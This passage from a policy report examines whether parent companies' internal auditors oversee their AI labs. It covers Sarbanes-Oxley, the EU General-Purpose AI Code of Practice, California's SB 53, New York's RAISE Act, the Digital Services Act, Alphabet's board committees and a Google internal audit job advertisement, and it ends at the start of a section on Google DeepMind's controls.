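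Section 302 seems more promising, because the officers certify the whole report, not only the accounts. If an annual report misdescribed the company's safety testing in a way that mattered to investors, the chief executive and chief financial officer would have certified a false statement. The controls they certify must also bring them material information from across the group. An internal auditor could therefore justify tracing a serious warning from the AI lab to find out who received it, whether anyone softened it, and whether it reached the two officers before they signed.

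That audit would be useful, and much more relevant to safety than anything in section 404. But it would cover only information that matters to investors. It would also check whether warnings were passed on, not whether the lab's tests were good enough to produce them, so a lab with poor tests and excellent reporting would do well.

### Why the work attracts internal auditors

Management needs its controls tested before it publishes its assessment, and internal auditors can do that testing. The outside auditors may also rely on tests that internal auditors have already done, or have internal auditors assist them directly, which reduces their own work.

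Under AS 2201, outside auditors must first assess the competence and objectivity of anyone whose work they use. The PCAOB normally expects internal auditors to be more competent and objective than other employees, since testing is their main job. As the risk attached to a control rises, the outside auditors must do more of the work themselves. This probably leaves internal auditors with much of the routine testing, such as checking that the right manager approved each payroll change, while the outside firm makes the harder judgments. Years of such testing give internal auditors useful experience, but not the kind they would most need in an AI lab.

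These incentives all favor auditing financial controls over auditing the AI lab. An hour that an internal auditor spends on payroll controls can save the outside firm time, and it lowers the risk that the company will have to announce a "material weakness", a flaw serious enough that management cannot call its financial controls effective. The chief executive, who faces prison for a knowingly false certification, has a personal interest in the work. An hour spent on the lab's capability tests doesn't save the outside firm any time or help anyone meet a Sarbanes-Oxley deadline. A chief audit executive who is short of staff could therefore keep choosing payroll even while believing that safety is important.

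Doing management's testing can also weaken internal auditors' independence, because they are helping management reach a conclusion that the board might want them to check. A company can avoid this by giving the testing to a separate controls team in the finance department, which also frees the auditors for other work.

The share of audit time that Sarbanes-Oxley takes varies with such choices, and companies don't normally publish their audit plans. Even an exact percentage could mislead, because the size of the team matters too. A team of ten that spends half its time on financial controls has the equivalent of five people to cover all the company's other risks. With the same percentage, a team of 200 has 100, which is ample for a serious audit of an AI lab if the chief audit executive wants one. For a group as rich as Alphabet or Microsoft, how auditors use the rest of their time seems more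 important than the share that Sarbanes-Oxley takes.

### Are parent functions built around financial controls?

A parent's internal auditors are, to some extent, financial auditors who would struggle in an AI lab. The committee they report to exists largely to oversee the accounts. Alphabet's charter, for example, calls financial reporting its audit committee's "main responsibility". The Act also requires companies to disclose whether their audit committee has at least one financial expert and, if not, why not. It has no matching rule for an expert in computer security or AI. Directors with a financial background will find a report on revenue controls easier to question than one on a model's ability to help with a cyberattack.

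But "built around" is too strong, because Sarbanes-Oxley guarantees financial controls a place in the year's work without preventing auditors from doing anything else. Internal audit is decades older than the Act, and the IIA's standards cover governance and risk management in general. The New York exchange's rule also covers a company's risk management processes, not just financial ones. Internal auditors at large companies commonly examine privacy, security and legal compliance too. A team that has checked whether engineers delete customers' data on request has already had to learn an unfamiliar technical system and test a promise largely unrelated to the accounts.

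Some of the financial work is also technical, because a company's accounts come from computer systems. Auditors have to know who can get into those systems and who can change them. They might search the list of people with access to the payroll system for employees who have left or moved to other jobs. They might also pick 30 changes to the billing software and check that someone other than the programmer approved each one. Auditors could apply the same methods to the files that make up a model and to changes in how the lab trains it.

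Experience testing access controls is the best argument for using the parent's existing auditors, and it is a good one for model security. But auditors test access to the payroll system because payroll feeds the accounts, and a research cluster that holds an unreleased model may not. The auditors would know how to test the cluster but might never have done so. A company that cites its Sarbanes-Oxley work on access controls as evidence of model security should be able to name the systems its auditors tested.

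### Where the financial method breaks down

Some habits from financial auditing would serve an AI lab well. AS 2201 ranks the kinds of evidence an auditor can collect, from weakest to strongest: asking people, watching them work, reading their records, and carrying out the control again. Asking people is never enough by itself. An auditor trained this way wouldn't accept a safety team's word that it reviews every release.

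The PCAOB judges the severity of a weakness by whether there is a reasonable possibility that the controls will fail to stop an error and by how large that error might be, not by whether an error has occurred. Applied to AI, this means that a lab can't defend a weak release process by pointing out that none of its models has yet caused a disaster.

Other Sarbanes-Oxley habits would be dangerous in AI safety audits, such as judging controls as of a single date. Under section 404, management and the auditors assess the controls in place at the end of the financial year. If a company finds a broken control in March, replaces it in September and runs the new one long enough for the auditors to test it, they don't need to test the old one for their opinion on the controls. This is reasonable for accounts, because accountants can usually correct a wrong entry before publication. But if a lab's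 release review was broken in March and the lab published a dangerous model's files that month, fixing the review by December wouldn't let the lab recall the model. An AI safety auditor would therefore need to reach a conclusion about every important release during the year.

Financial auditors also accept that a control can be effective without working every time. If one of 60 payroll changes lacked an approval, they would consider why, and might still conclude that the control works, because one wrong salary won't make a huge company's accounts misleading. But one missed safety test in 60 releases could be the one that would have found a serious problem. A company can also generally overstate an account by no more than the amount recorded in it, as AS 2201 points out, while the harm from a model has no comparable limit.

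The PCAOB's test for relying on other people's work would also be hard to meet at an AI lab. Outside auditors should not use the work of anyone with low competence or low objectivity, even if that person is strong in the other respect. A researcher who helped build the model may not be objective enough, and a financial auditor from the parent may not be competent enough. Neither should check the lab's most important safety tests alone if those tests are held to the standard that outside auditors already apply to the parent's payroll.

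## What AI laws and codes require, and of which company in the group

Sarbanes-Oxley hardly applies to an AI lab's safety tests. Newer laws in Europe, California and New York deal with AI safety directly, but none of them requires a parent company's internal auditors to examine its lab. The closest thing to such a requirement is in a voluntary European code. The EU's Digital Services Act, which covers large online platforms, has much stricter rules on independent checks and already applies to a Google company.

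| Instrument | Company with the duty | Independent internal assurance? | Who receives the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | The AI provider that signed it | Yes, but not necessarily from internal audit | The board or another independent body |
| California's SB 53 | The company that trained the model | No | Nobody (the state and the public get risk information) |
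| New York's RAISE Act | The company that trained the model | No | Nobody (the state and the public get risk information) |
| EU Digital Services Act | The company that provides the platform | An independent compliance function, plus a yearly outside audit | The company's management body, regulators and the public |

### Commitment 8 of the EU Code

The EU's AI Act puts duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. Providers of models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, have extra duties. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines for providers lists these as evaluating the model, assessing and reducing its systemic risks, reporting serious incidents and keeping the model secure, but doesn't list internal audit.

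The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, is more detailed. A provider can sign it as a way to show that it complies with the Act. Zacherl (2025), in *Code of Practice*, reproduces the full text. Under Commitment 8, a signatory must define who is responsible for systemic risk at every level of the organisation. This includes who is responsible for giving "the management body in its supervisory function or another suitable independent body" assurance on whether the signatory's risk processes are adequate. The management body, usually the board of directors, runs the company and supervises its executives under national law.

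The Code requires a signatory to give somebody the job of internal assurance, because its glossary treats any list that follows the word "including" as a minimum. But among the levels of the organisation that share responsibilities, the Code lists internal assurance providers, such as an internal audit function, only "if available". A signatory without internal auditors could apparently give the job to someone else.

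The Code also describes an arrangement that a signatory can adopt to be fairly sure of complying. A board committee oversees systemic risk. The executives who run research and products own the risk, and another executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors it. A party such as the chief audit executive or "a relevant sub-committee" is responsible for assurance, with support from an internal audit function "or equivalent". Signatories must have internal assurance, and internal audit is one way to provide it. Alphabet and Microsoft have internal auditors they could use, but they could still choose an equivalent.

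The Code says the executive who monitors risk must not also be responsible for research or product development. It sets no such condition for the person who gives assurance, although the chief audit executive would normally meet it anyway. The measure on assurance also doesn't specify how often assurance must happen or what evidence it needs. Another measure calls for a yearly assessment of whether the signatory has followed its own safety framework, but the signatory can do this assessment itself.

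The Code's commitments apply to the signatory, so the assurance would most naturally go to the signatory's own board. For Microsoft Corporation, that is the parent's board. If the signatory is Google LLC, which Alphabet wholly owns, the natural recipient would be whatever body governs Google LLC, and Commitment 8 doesn't require the findings to reach Alphabet's directors. Alphabet's board could perhaps serve as the other "suitable independent body". The Code doesn't define how independent that body must be, so an internal safety council might also qualify, though one made up of the lab's own executives shouldn't.

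Alphabet's internal auditors could not plausibly count as independent external parties at Google, either. The Code defines such a party as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the signatory, its subsidiaries or its associates. The definition doesn't mention the signatory's parent, but Alphabet gets nearly all its revenue from Google, so its employees are hardly financially independent of Google.

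The Code requires a signatory to send the European AI Office a Model Report justifying its decision to release a model, normally by the time of the release. The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The report must contain the relevant test results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and any available reports from outside evaluators. The Code doesn't require the signatory to send a regulator its internal assurance results, such as an internal audit report. However, the signatory must keep track of its risk processes and key decisions and show them to the AI Office on request. The AI Office could probably obtain an internal audit report that way, if it knew to ask for one.

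### Who signed for each group

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists the signatories by company name. Google, Microsoft and Amazon are on the list, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Alphabet, Google DeepMind and Meta are not on it. According to the Commission's *General FAQ* (2025) on signing the Code, someone with authority to bind the provider, such as a senior executive, must sign the form. The public list gives neither that person's name nor the exact legal entity, so an outsider can't tell from it whether "Google" means Google LLC, Google Ireland Limited or another company.

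Policy executives made the public announcements. Silicon Canals quotes Nanna-Louise Linde, Microsoft's vice president for European government affairs, on the decision to sign, and Joel Kaplan, Meta's global affairs chief, on the decision to refuse. Kent Walker, who holds a similar post at Google, announced that Google would sign. None of these statements establishes which board would be told about the company's risk controls.

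A company that doesn't sign the Code must still obey the AI Act. The Commission expects it to explain how its own measures meet the Act's requirements, for instance by comparing them with the Code, and warns that it may face more requests for information. Meta hasn't signed, so it has no duty under Commitment 8, but it might have to explain what it does instead of internal assurance. Signatories can withdraw at any time.

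### When one company builds the model and another sells it

Under the AI Act, a provider is a company or other body that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. For example, under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines, if company A has company B develop a model on its behalf and A then places the model on the market, A is the provider.

This seems to fit Google DeepMind. DeepMind Technologies Limited provides research and development services to other companies in the group, and the public buys Gemini under Google's name. If so, the provider is a Google company, and the British company doesn't have a provider's duties, even if its researchers did much of the work. Under the guidelines, each case is assessed individually. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

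The answer is different when the builder supplies its model to a customer that puts it into a product. Suppose OpenAI first makes a model available in the EU to Microsoft, which builds it into Copilot. OpenAI is then the provider of the model, and Microsoft may be the provider of the AI system, meaning the product built around it. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that each can have its own duties. If OpenAI supplied the model outside the EU, it would still be the model's provider once Copilot reached the EU, unless it had clearly ruled out the model's use there. Commitment 8 would cover OpenAI's management of the model's risks, and Microsoft's auditors would not need to examine that.

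Microsoft could become the provider of a modified model if it changed the original enough. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the original took 6 × 10^25 operations, Microsoft would have to use more than 2 × 10^25 on further training, and few modifications are that large. If Microsoft AI builds a model itself, there is little doubt that Microsoft is the provider, because a division and its company are the same legal person.

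### Enforcement at the end of 2026

Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to request documents, get access to models and order a provider to reduce risks. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The maximum could therefore differ greatly depending on which company is the provider. Three percent of DeepMind Technologies Limited's 2024 revenue is about £40 million, while for a company with a turnover of €300 billion it would be €9 billion.

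The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their extra duties. The AI Office has also launched a whistleblower tool, which an employee could presumably use to report that a company had documented assurance work it did not carry out. Providers have until August 2, 2027 to bring models they released before August 2025 into compliance.

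The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. Its best-known change postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for systems inside regulated products (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). These rules cover particular uses of AI, and the delay doesn't apply to the duties of model providers.

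The AI Office now has sole responsibility for supervising an AI system built on a general-purpose model when the providers of the system and the model belong to the same undertaking, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Exceptions include some systems in law enforcement and finance. If one Google company provided a model and another provided a product built on it, the AI Office could generally supervise both and inspect their premises. The companies keep their separate duties, though, and their parent doesn't acquire a duty to audit them.

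The amendments didn't make the Code binding either. In the recitals to the new regulation, the European Union says such codes have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity. Google could fully comply with Commitment 8 and still have to answer the AI Office's questions about whether its controls worked.

### California and New York

California's governor approved the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on September 29, 2025 (GovBuddy, *SB 53*), and it took effect in January 2026. It covers "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer counts as "large", and has more duties, if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year (DLA Piper, 2025). Affiliates are companies under common control, so a parent and its subsidiaries qualify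 but a minority shareholder usually wouldn't.

Under this rule, a lab with $20 million in revenue is a large developer if its parent earns $200 billion, while an independent lab with $400 million is not. The parent's revenue doesn't make the parent itself a developer, and the duties stay with the company that trained the model. The EU, by contrast, assigns duties mainly according to which company puts a model on the market under its own name. The two laws could therefore place duties on different companies in the group for the same Gemini model.

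California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and transparency reports, and to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The framework must describe both the internal governance practices that ensure staff carry it out and the developer's use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks. Both are duties to describe an approach, so a developer could meet the governance requirement by describing a committee of executives. SB 53 does not require that committee to be independent or internal audit to check its work.

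Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes that early proposals would have included third-party audits. SB 53 passed without that requirement. Another analysis for the California Legislature describes the law as much narrower than SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, and as a "very light-touch approach" based on transparency.

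SB 53 requires a large developer to let employees report serious dangers anonymously inside the company, and to share those reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least every quarter. In a group, those directors are the ones at the company that trained the model. A warning from a Google DeepMind researcher could go through this channel without reaching Alphabet's board, unless Alphabet itself counted as the developer.

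New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is similar to California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to amend it, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The amended Act uses the same $500 million threshold, again counting affiliates, and also requires developers to publish a framework that describes their internal governance. Developers have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. An early version of the bill would have required a yearly third-party audit, but the final law omits this too.

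In December 2025, President Donald Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked for a proposal for federal legislation that would override many of them. The order can't cancel a state law by itself; that would take Congress or the courts. If either displaced SB 53 and the RAISE Act, the public would lose the frameworks and the states would lose the incident reports. Audit duties wouldn't change, because neither law contains any.

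### What the EU requires of large platforms

EU lawmakers have gone much further with online platforms. The strictest rules in the Digital Services Act apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including YouTube and Google Search. Google Ireland Limited, a subsidiary, must comply with these rules for both services.

Article 41 requires Google Ireland to have a compliance function that is independent of its operations and has enough authority and resources. The head of compliance is a senior manager who reports directly to the company's management body, and the company can't remove that person without the body's approval. Under the Three Lines Model, the function's work is mostly second-line. The compliance officers also organise and supervise an audit by an outside firm.

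Article 37 requires that audit at least once a year, at the company's expense. It covers the company's duties under the Act, including the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks such as the spread of illegal content. The auditor must not have sold the company related non-audit services in the previous 12 months, and can't audit it for more than ten years in a row. The fee can't depend on the result. The auditor's opinion must be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If it is not "positive", the company has one month to set out how it will follow the auditor's recommendations, or to justify not following them and describe what it will do instead.

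Google Ireland must send the audit report to the Commission and the Irish regulator and publish it within three months of receiving it, though it may remove confidential information from the public version. One weakness is that the company chooses and pays its own auditor. But outsiders can read the auditor's conclusions, which they can't do with an ordinary internal audit.

An outside auditor must therefore check each year how Google Ireland handles the risks of YouTube, but no law requires an audit of how Google decides that a Gemini model is safe enough to release. The AI Code provides for outside evaluators to test many models, but they needn't examine that decision. Oversight of platforms and of AI overlaps somewhat where AI is part of a platform. The AI Office supervises AI systems inside very large platforms and search engines, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation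 enters into force*, and a platform audit could cover an AI feature in Google Search. That audit would cover the feature's effects on people who use Search, but probably not the lab's tests of whether the underlying model can help with a cyberattack.

### What a parent may leave unaudited

Under these AI laws, a parent could keep its internal auditors out of its AI lab altogether. SB 53 and the RAISE Act give them no role. The Code requires internal assurance, but a sub-committee and a review team inside the signatory could provide it. Google could therefore meet Commitment 8 even if Alphabet's auditors did no work on AI. If Google withdrew from the Code, it would no longer have to meet the internal assurance requirement, but without any independent check it might struggle to persuade the AI Office that its controls were adequate.

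Models that a company uses only internally are a harder case. The Commission's guidelines treat a model as on the market if the company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. A model that runs part of a cloud service might therefore count as on the market, while one that researchers use only to develop the next model might not, even though it could be the company's most capable. California requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the developers write both the assessments and the summaries.

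Companies can also create legal duties for themselves, because SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its published framework, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If a framework promised that group internal audit would review every major release, skipping a review would break the law. A cautious lawyer might advise leaving internal audit out of the framework, even at a company whose auditors do examine the lab, so a framework that doesn't mention internal audit is only weak evidence that no audit takes place.

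## Alphabet: who hears the auditors and who oversees AI risk

Alphabet doesn't need a law to send its internal auditors into Google DeepMind, and in July 2026 Google advertised for an auditor whose duties include the lab. If that auditor finds something serious, the finding should reach a board committee whose written duties are mostly financial. Since October 2025, a second committee has overseen Alphabet's main legal and operational risks. Neither committee's charter, which sets out its duties, mentions AI.

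### The division of October 2025

Alphabet's Audit and Compliance Committee used to both hear from the auditors and oversee AI risk. Investor Alliance for Human Rights' 2023 shareholder proposal, *Establish a Risk Oversight Committee*, quoted the long list of risks in the committee's charter, which ranged from finance and competition to civil and human rights. On October 22, 2025, the board renamed it the Audit Committee, shortened its list of risks and created a separate Risk and Compliance Committee.

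The Audit Committee still oversees internal audit's annual plan, independence and performance. Under the revised charter that Alphabet publishes, the committee's chair also meets the head of internal audit separately at least once a quarter. The auditors address their reports to management, and the committee reviews any significant issues in them. The separate meeting is probably the most valuable part of the arrangement because the head of internal audit can use it to mention what a report leaves out, such as an executive who kept refusing to hand over files.

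In other respects the charter gives internal audit a fairly modest place. The committee appoints the outside auditors but only "reviews" the appointment of the internal audit head. When it oversees the company's internal controls, it relies on information from management and the outside auditors, and the charter doesn't name the internal auditors as a source. The committee's channel for anonymous complaints covers accounting, accounting controls and auditing. A researcher who knew that the lab had skipped a safety test would need another route, such as the one California's SB 53 requires.

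The charter assigns the Audit Committee financial risks, including tax, accounting and the company's investments, and risks to operations and infrastructure, particularly reliability, business continuity and capacity. The second category would clearly cover a failure that shut down Google's data centers, but it is unclear whether either category would cover a model that gave useful help with a cyberattack.

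Under Alphabet's *Risk and Compliance Committee* charter, the new committee oversees the company's main legal, policy, reputational and operational risks and its compliance with laws and regulations. It must meet at least four times a year. It has full access to the company's records and staff, can hire its own advisers, and receives reports from management. The charter doesn't mention internal audit. It also states that the committee gives no "expert or special assurance" about compliance. That is sensible because three part-time directors can't test controls themselves, but the charter doesn't specify who should test them for the committee.

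Alphabet describes the new arrangement in its 2026 proxy statement, the document it sends shareholders before their annual vote. The risks on the old list fit into the new arrangement roughly as follows.

| Risk in the old charter | Who oversees it since October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Financial | Audit Committee |
| Operational | Both committees, in different words |
| Legal, regulatory, compliance, competition | Risk and Compliance Committee |
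| Reputational | Risk and Compliance Committee |
| Data privacy and security | Full board |
| Civil and human rights | Neither charter names it |
| Sustainability | Neither charter names it |

The old list did not include AI, so the board did not take responsibility for it away from anyone. It is still clear who oversees some AI risks. The theft of an unreleased model would be a cybersecurity failure, which is a matter for the full board. A fine under the EU's AI Act would be a legal risk, which goes to the new committee. It is less clear who oversees the danger that a model might pose to the public before anyone has broken a law or sued.

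### How wide the gap is

Alphabet's internal auditors report to the Audit Committee, while the Risk and Compliance Committee oversees most of the risks that matter for AI. In practice the two committees are closely connected, because the same three directors sit on both: Roger Ferguson, Marty Chávez and Robin Washington. Ferguson chairs both, so he can use what the head of internal audit tells him when he leads the Risk and Compliance Committee.

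The Audit Committee's duties also extend beyond its two groups of risks. It still discusses Alphabet's "major risk exposures" with management, and the charter doesn't restrict these to financial ones. The committee can investigate any matter that comes to its attention, and the charter describes its list of duties as a guide that the committee may add to. The Risk and Compliance Committee can ask any employee, including the head of internal audit, to attend a meeting. Neither charter prevents the auditors from looking at model releases if these three directors want them to.

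But the link depends on who the members are, and the board can replace them at any time. It might reasonably want John Hennessy, its chair and a computer scientist, on the committee that deals with operational risk. Ferguson is chief investment officer of Red Cell Partners, Chávez is a partner at Sixth Street Partners, and Washington runs operations and finance at Salesforce, though those jobs don't mean that they lack technical knowledge. If the board changed only one committee, some directors would oversee the risks without hearing from the auditors, unless they used their right to attend the other committee's meetings.

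The number of meetings is a poor guide to how seriously the board takes either job. In 2025 the Audit Committee met thirteen times and the new committee once, but the new committee existed for only the last ten weeks of the year. One meeting in ten weeks is about five a year, slightly more than its charter requires. The Audit Committee also has a lot of routine work, such as reviewing the accounts and the earnings announcement every quarter, and for most of 2025 it was still responsible for compliance. The 2026 count, which Alphabet would normally publish in the spring of 2027, will be more informative.

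If somebody audits the lab, significant findings have a clear path to the board. Suppose, for example, that an internal auditor reviews the last eight Gemini releases and finds that the lab launched two of them before its reviewers had seen the final test results. Nobody was hurt and no money was lost. The auditor reports this to the lab's managers, who promise to fix it. If the head of internal audit considers the issue significant, the Audit Committee reviews it, and Ferguson can ask about it in private. He can then put it on the Risk and Compliance Committee's agenda as an operational risk, or take it to the full board.

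The split matters more when the auditors choose what to audit. The Audit Committee oversees the annual audit plan, and its members will naturally check first that the plan covers the risks their charter assigns to them. The Risk and Compliance Committee reviews legal and operational risks in more depth, but its charter gives it no say in the plan. A member worried about AI releases would have to remember to raise the matter with the Audit Committee. The board could fix this easily by adding a sentence to the Risk and Compliance Committee's charter that requires the head of internal audit to consult the committee on the plan and report to it on the risks it oversees.

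The charter also says that the Risk and Compliance Committee is not responsible for any risk that the board or another committee oversees directly. Alphabet says the full board oversees AI, so a strict reading of the charter could exclude AI from the new committee's responsibilities altogether. The board evidently doesn't read it that way, since it told shareholders in 2026 that the committee's work includes risks related to AI "as needed". But it didn't explain who decides when the committee is needed.

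### A committee that came from a lawsuit

In an April 2026 letter, Hennessy told shareholders that the new committee reflected the board's "commitment to robust oversight". He didn't mention that a legal settlement had required the committee.

In December 2021, two public pension funds, from Detroit and Bucks County, Pennsylvania, sued Alphabet's directors and top executives on the company's behalf. They claimed the directors had ignored years of warnings about antitrust violations at Google. The defendants denied wrongdoing. Alphabet's *Joint Stipulation and Agreement of Settlement* (2025) required the board to create a Risk and Compliance Committee, rename the old committee and remove some compliance duties from that committee's charter. Judge Rita Lin gave final approval on September 30, 2025, according to Law360's *In re Alphabet, Inc., Shareholder Derivative Litigation*. She entered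 the judgment on October 22, as Bloomberg Government's *Alphabet Investor Suit Ends After $500 Million Deal for Reforms* (2025) reports, and both committees' charters carry that date.

"The committee is a hundred percent this lawsuit," Alphabet's lawyer, Boris Feldman, told the judge in July 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Transcript of Proceedings* (2025). He added that he didn't believe the company would otherwise have agreed to it, and called it a bigger fight than the money. Feldman had an interest in persuading the judge that the settlement was valuable, but the written record supports him. In *Defendants' Response to Order Requesting Supplemental Briefing* (2025), Alphabet acknowledged that the committee did not yet exist and that creating it would require restructuring the board's governance. The company had already begun setting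 up the settlement's management bodies, after the funds sued.

The funds' lawyers wanted a separate committee for compliance because they thought the old one was too busy with the accounts. Patrick Coughlin told the judge that an audit committee is concerned with "the numbers". Scott+Scott's *Co-Lead Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Final Approval of Settlement* (2025) describes compliance as competing for attention with financial controls. If the lawyers were right, the settlement moved compliance away from an overloaded committee but left internal audit there. Nobody seems to have intended this. The clause on the two committees doesn't mention internal audit, which probably stayed under the old committee because the dispute was about something else.

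Coughlin also argued that some warnings had reached the board and nothing had changed. Others, he said, had never got beyond the managers of individual products, who made deals that were good for their own business without anyone asking whether they were legal. A lab that decides for itself which test results are worth reporting could also keep warnings from reaching the board.

The settlement relies mostly on better reporting by management. Alphabet must maintain a Trust and Compliance Council that meets at least quarterly and includes senior vice presidents who report directly to the chief executive. A steering committee of vice presidents supports the council and meets at least six times a year. The council helps the Risk and Compliance Committee monitor compliance at Google LLC and its subsidiaries, including the British DeepMind company. Kent Walker, Alphabet's chief legal officer, co-chairs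 the council. The settlement allows others, such as the head of internal audit, to report to the Risk and Compliance Committee, but doesn't require it.

The settlement's use of the word "Assurance" could also mislead a reader looking for independent checks. The compliance function must include or consult a team of that name, which monitors and tests controls, but this is second-line work when done inside a compliance function.

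The new committee may well end up dealing with AI safety as a matter of legal compliance. Under SB 53, for example, a skipped test could be a compliance failure as well as a safety problem. Alphabet also promised to spend at least $500 million on compliance over up to ten years, and Feldman told the judge that much of it might go to complying with AI regulation in Europe. When the funds' lawyers raised AI themselves, they were mainly worried that Google would use its dominance in search to promote its AI products unfairly, and they said little about whether the products were dangerous.

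Alphabet can't easily undo the arrangement before the autumn of 2029, because most of the terms last for at least four years after final approval and the court can enforce them. Once they expire, the board could merge the two committees again.

### What shareholders asked for

Shareholders had been asking for changes to the old committee before the settlement. The 2023 proposal asked for an independent assessment of how well the Audit and Compliance Committee oversaw risks to public well-being. Its title was misleading, because it mentioned a separate risk committee as one possible remedy but didn't ask the board to establish one. The risks it cited included AI, privacy, antitrust and disinformation on YouTube.

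A more specific 2024 proposal, also published by the Investor Alliance for Human Rights, asked the board to make the committee responsible for overseeing Alphabet's AI activities and to say so in the charter. The committee would also have had to ensure that management fully implemented the company's AI Principles, which included building and testing AI for safety. The shareholders argued that it was unclear how the board resolved conflicts between those principles and its financial goals. The board rewrote the charter the following year but didn't add AI to it.

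Investors led by SHARE, a Canadian organization that represents institutional shareholders, made the third attempt in 2026. They asked the board to give the Audit Committee formal oversight of AI, especially its risks to the human rights of users and others. SHARE (2026) argued that the October 2025 changes had left no committee clearly responsible for human rights, just as AI was becoming central to the business. It also pointed out that other companies, including Microsoft and Meta, had assigned AI oversight to a board committee.

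The board opposed the proposal. It replied that the full board was responsible for AI risks, including those to human rights, and that it discussed AI strategy regularly and at length. It also argued that broad charters let the committees respond as new risks arise. These arguments have some merit, because AI affects nearly everything Alphabet does, and the full board might pay less attention to AI if it handed oversight to three directors. The full board also has more technical expertise than most boards.

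However, a board could spend many hours discussing AI strategy without checking safety controls. The full board is also less independent than its committees, because its ten members include Sundar Pichai, to whom the head of Google DeepMind reports, and the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin. It helps that the independent directors meet without these three at every regular board meeting.

Unfortunately, neither side mentioned internal audit. The proposal would have given the committee that supervises the auditors explicit responsibility for AI, making it much harder for that committee to approve an audit plan that left out the lab.

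The proposal won 3.73% of the vote on June 5, 2026, with about 461 million votes for it and 11.9 billion against, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026). It had no chance of passing because insiders hold almost all of Alphabet's Class B shares, which carry ten votes each and make up 58.9% of the voting power. Page and Brin alone control 52.7%.

Alphabet doesn't publish votes by share class, but the same analysis estimates support among outside shareholders by assuming that Class B holders cast all 8.36 billion of their votes against the proposal. Removing those votes from the total of about 12.37 billion leaves roughly 4.01 billion, including abstentions, of which the 461 million votes in favor make up 11.5%. On the same basis, a proposal for a report on AI data use got 37.6%, and one on AI-generated misinformation got 28.6%. Outside shareholders evidently have some concerns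 about AI, but few supported changing the Audit Committee's charter to address them.

The analysis also suggests, incorrectly, that the 2026 proposal led Alphabet to create the Risk and Compliance Committee before the vote. The board approved the settlement in April 2025, and the proposal criticizes the charters that followed in October.

### The auditor for DeepMind

The best direct evidence here on whether the auditors examine the lab itself is Google's *Technology Auditor, Internal Audit* (2026), a job advertisement dated July 21. The successful applicant would be responsible for "audit programs covering DeepMind, Research, Platforms and Devices, and Health". The other three names are areas of Google's work, so "DeepMind" very probably means the whole lab and not just the British company. Google is the employer, but the job involves evaluating risks across Alphabet, which suggests that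 the auditor would join the group function that the Audit Committee oversees.

The advertisement is good evidence that Alphabet's auditors include Google DeepMind in their audit universe and have assigned someone to it. The charters don't mention the lab. The advertisement also qualifies Schuett's observation that Google DeepMind did not seem to have an internal audit function, since the lab may not need its own if Alphabet's auditors cover it properly.

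It is unclear from Google's advertisement whether the auditors cover the lab's safety work. It lists operational, financial, engineering and compliance risks in one place, and operational, financial, IT and compliance risks in another. Safety could fit under "operational" or "engineering", but so could how the lab buys computing equipment or licenses its training data.

The required qualifications suggest that Google wants a technology auditor more than an AI specialist. Applicants need a degree in business, accounting or finance, or equivalent practical experience, and four years in internal audit, risk or compliance. They must have supported technical audits that use programming and SQL, a language for searching databases, and have designed or tested internal controls. Google prefers but does not require experience auditing AI, which it includes in a long list with online advertising, hardware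 and e-commerce. It also prefers applicants who understand a programming language such as Python. It expects the person hired to use generative AI tools in the work, which is a different skill from auditing the people who build them.

Someone with this background could check the lab's release reviews and access controls, but would probably need a specialist's help to judge its tests for dangerous capabilities. According to the advertisement, the person would work with other auditors and data scientists, who may know more about AI. The post is not senior (the salary is $124,000 to $178,000 before bonus and shares), so if the lab's leaders disputed a finding, somebody more senior in internal audit would have to defend it.

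The job also gives the auditor some influence over what gets audited. Google wants the auditor to learn about risks from engineers and security staff, and to use that knowledge to inform the audit universe and the choice of audits. An auditor could therefore make the case for examining model releases. The job also involves advising business and engineering groups on controls, including for product launches. That could help the lab avoid mistakes, but an auditor who helped design a release control shouldn't later judge whether it works.

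The advertisement describes the job Google wanted done, and the actual work may differ. It doesn't show whether Google filled the post, how the auditor's time is split among the four areas, or what the annual plan contains. It supports the claim that Alphabet's auditors have responsibility for DeepMind, and makes it likely that they do some auditing there. To show that they give assurance about safety, Alphabet would have to disclose that they had tested particular safety controls, such as the lab's own release reviews, and what they concluded.

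## Google DeepMind's own safety controls and reviewers

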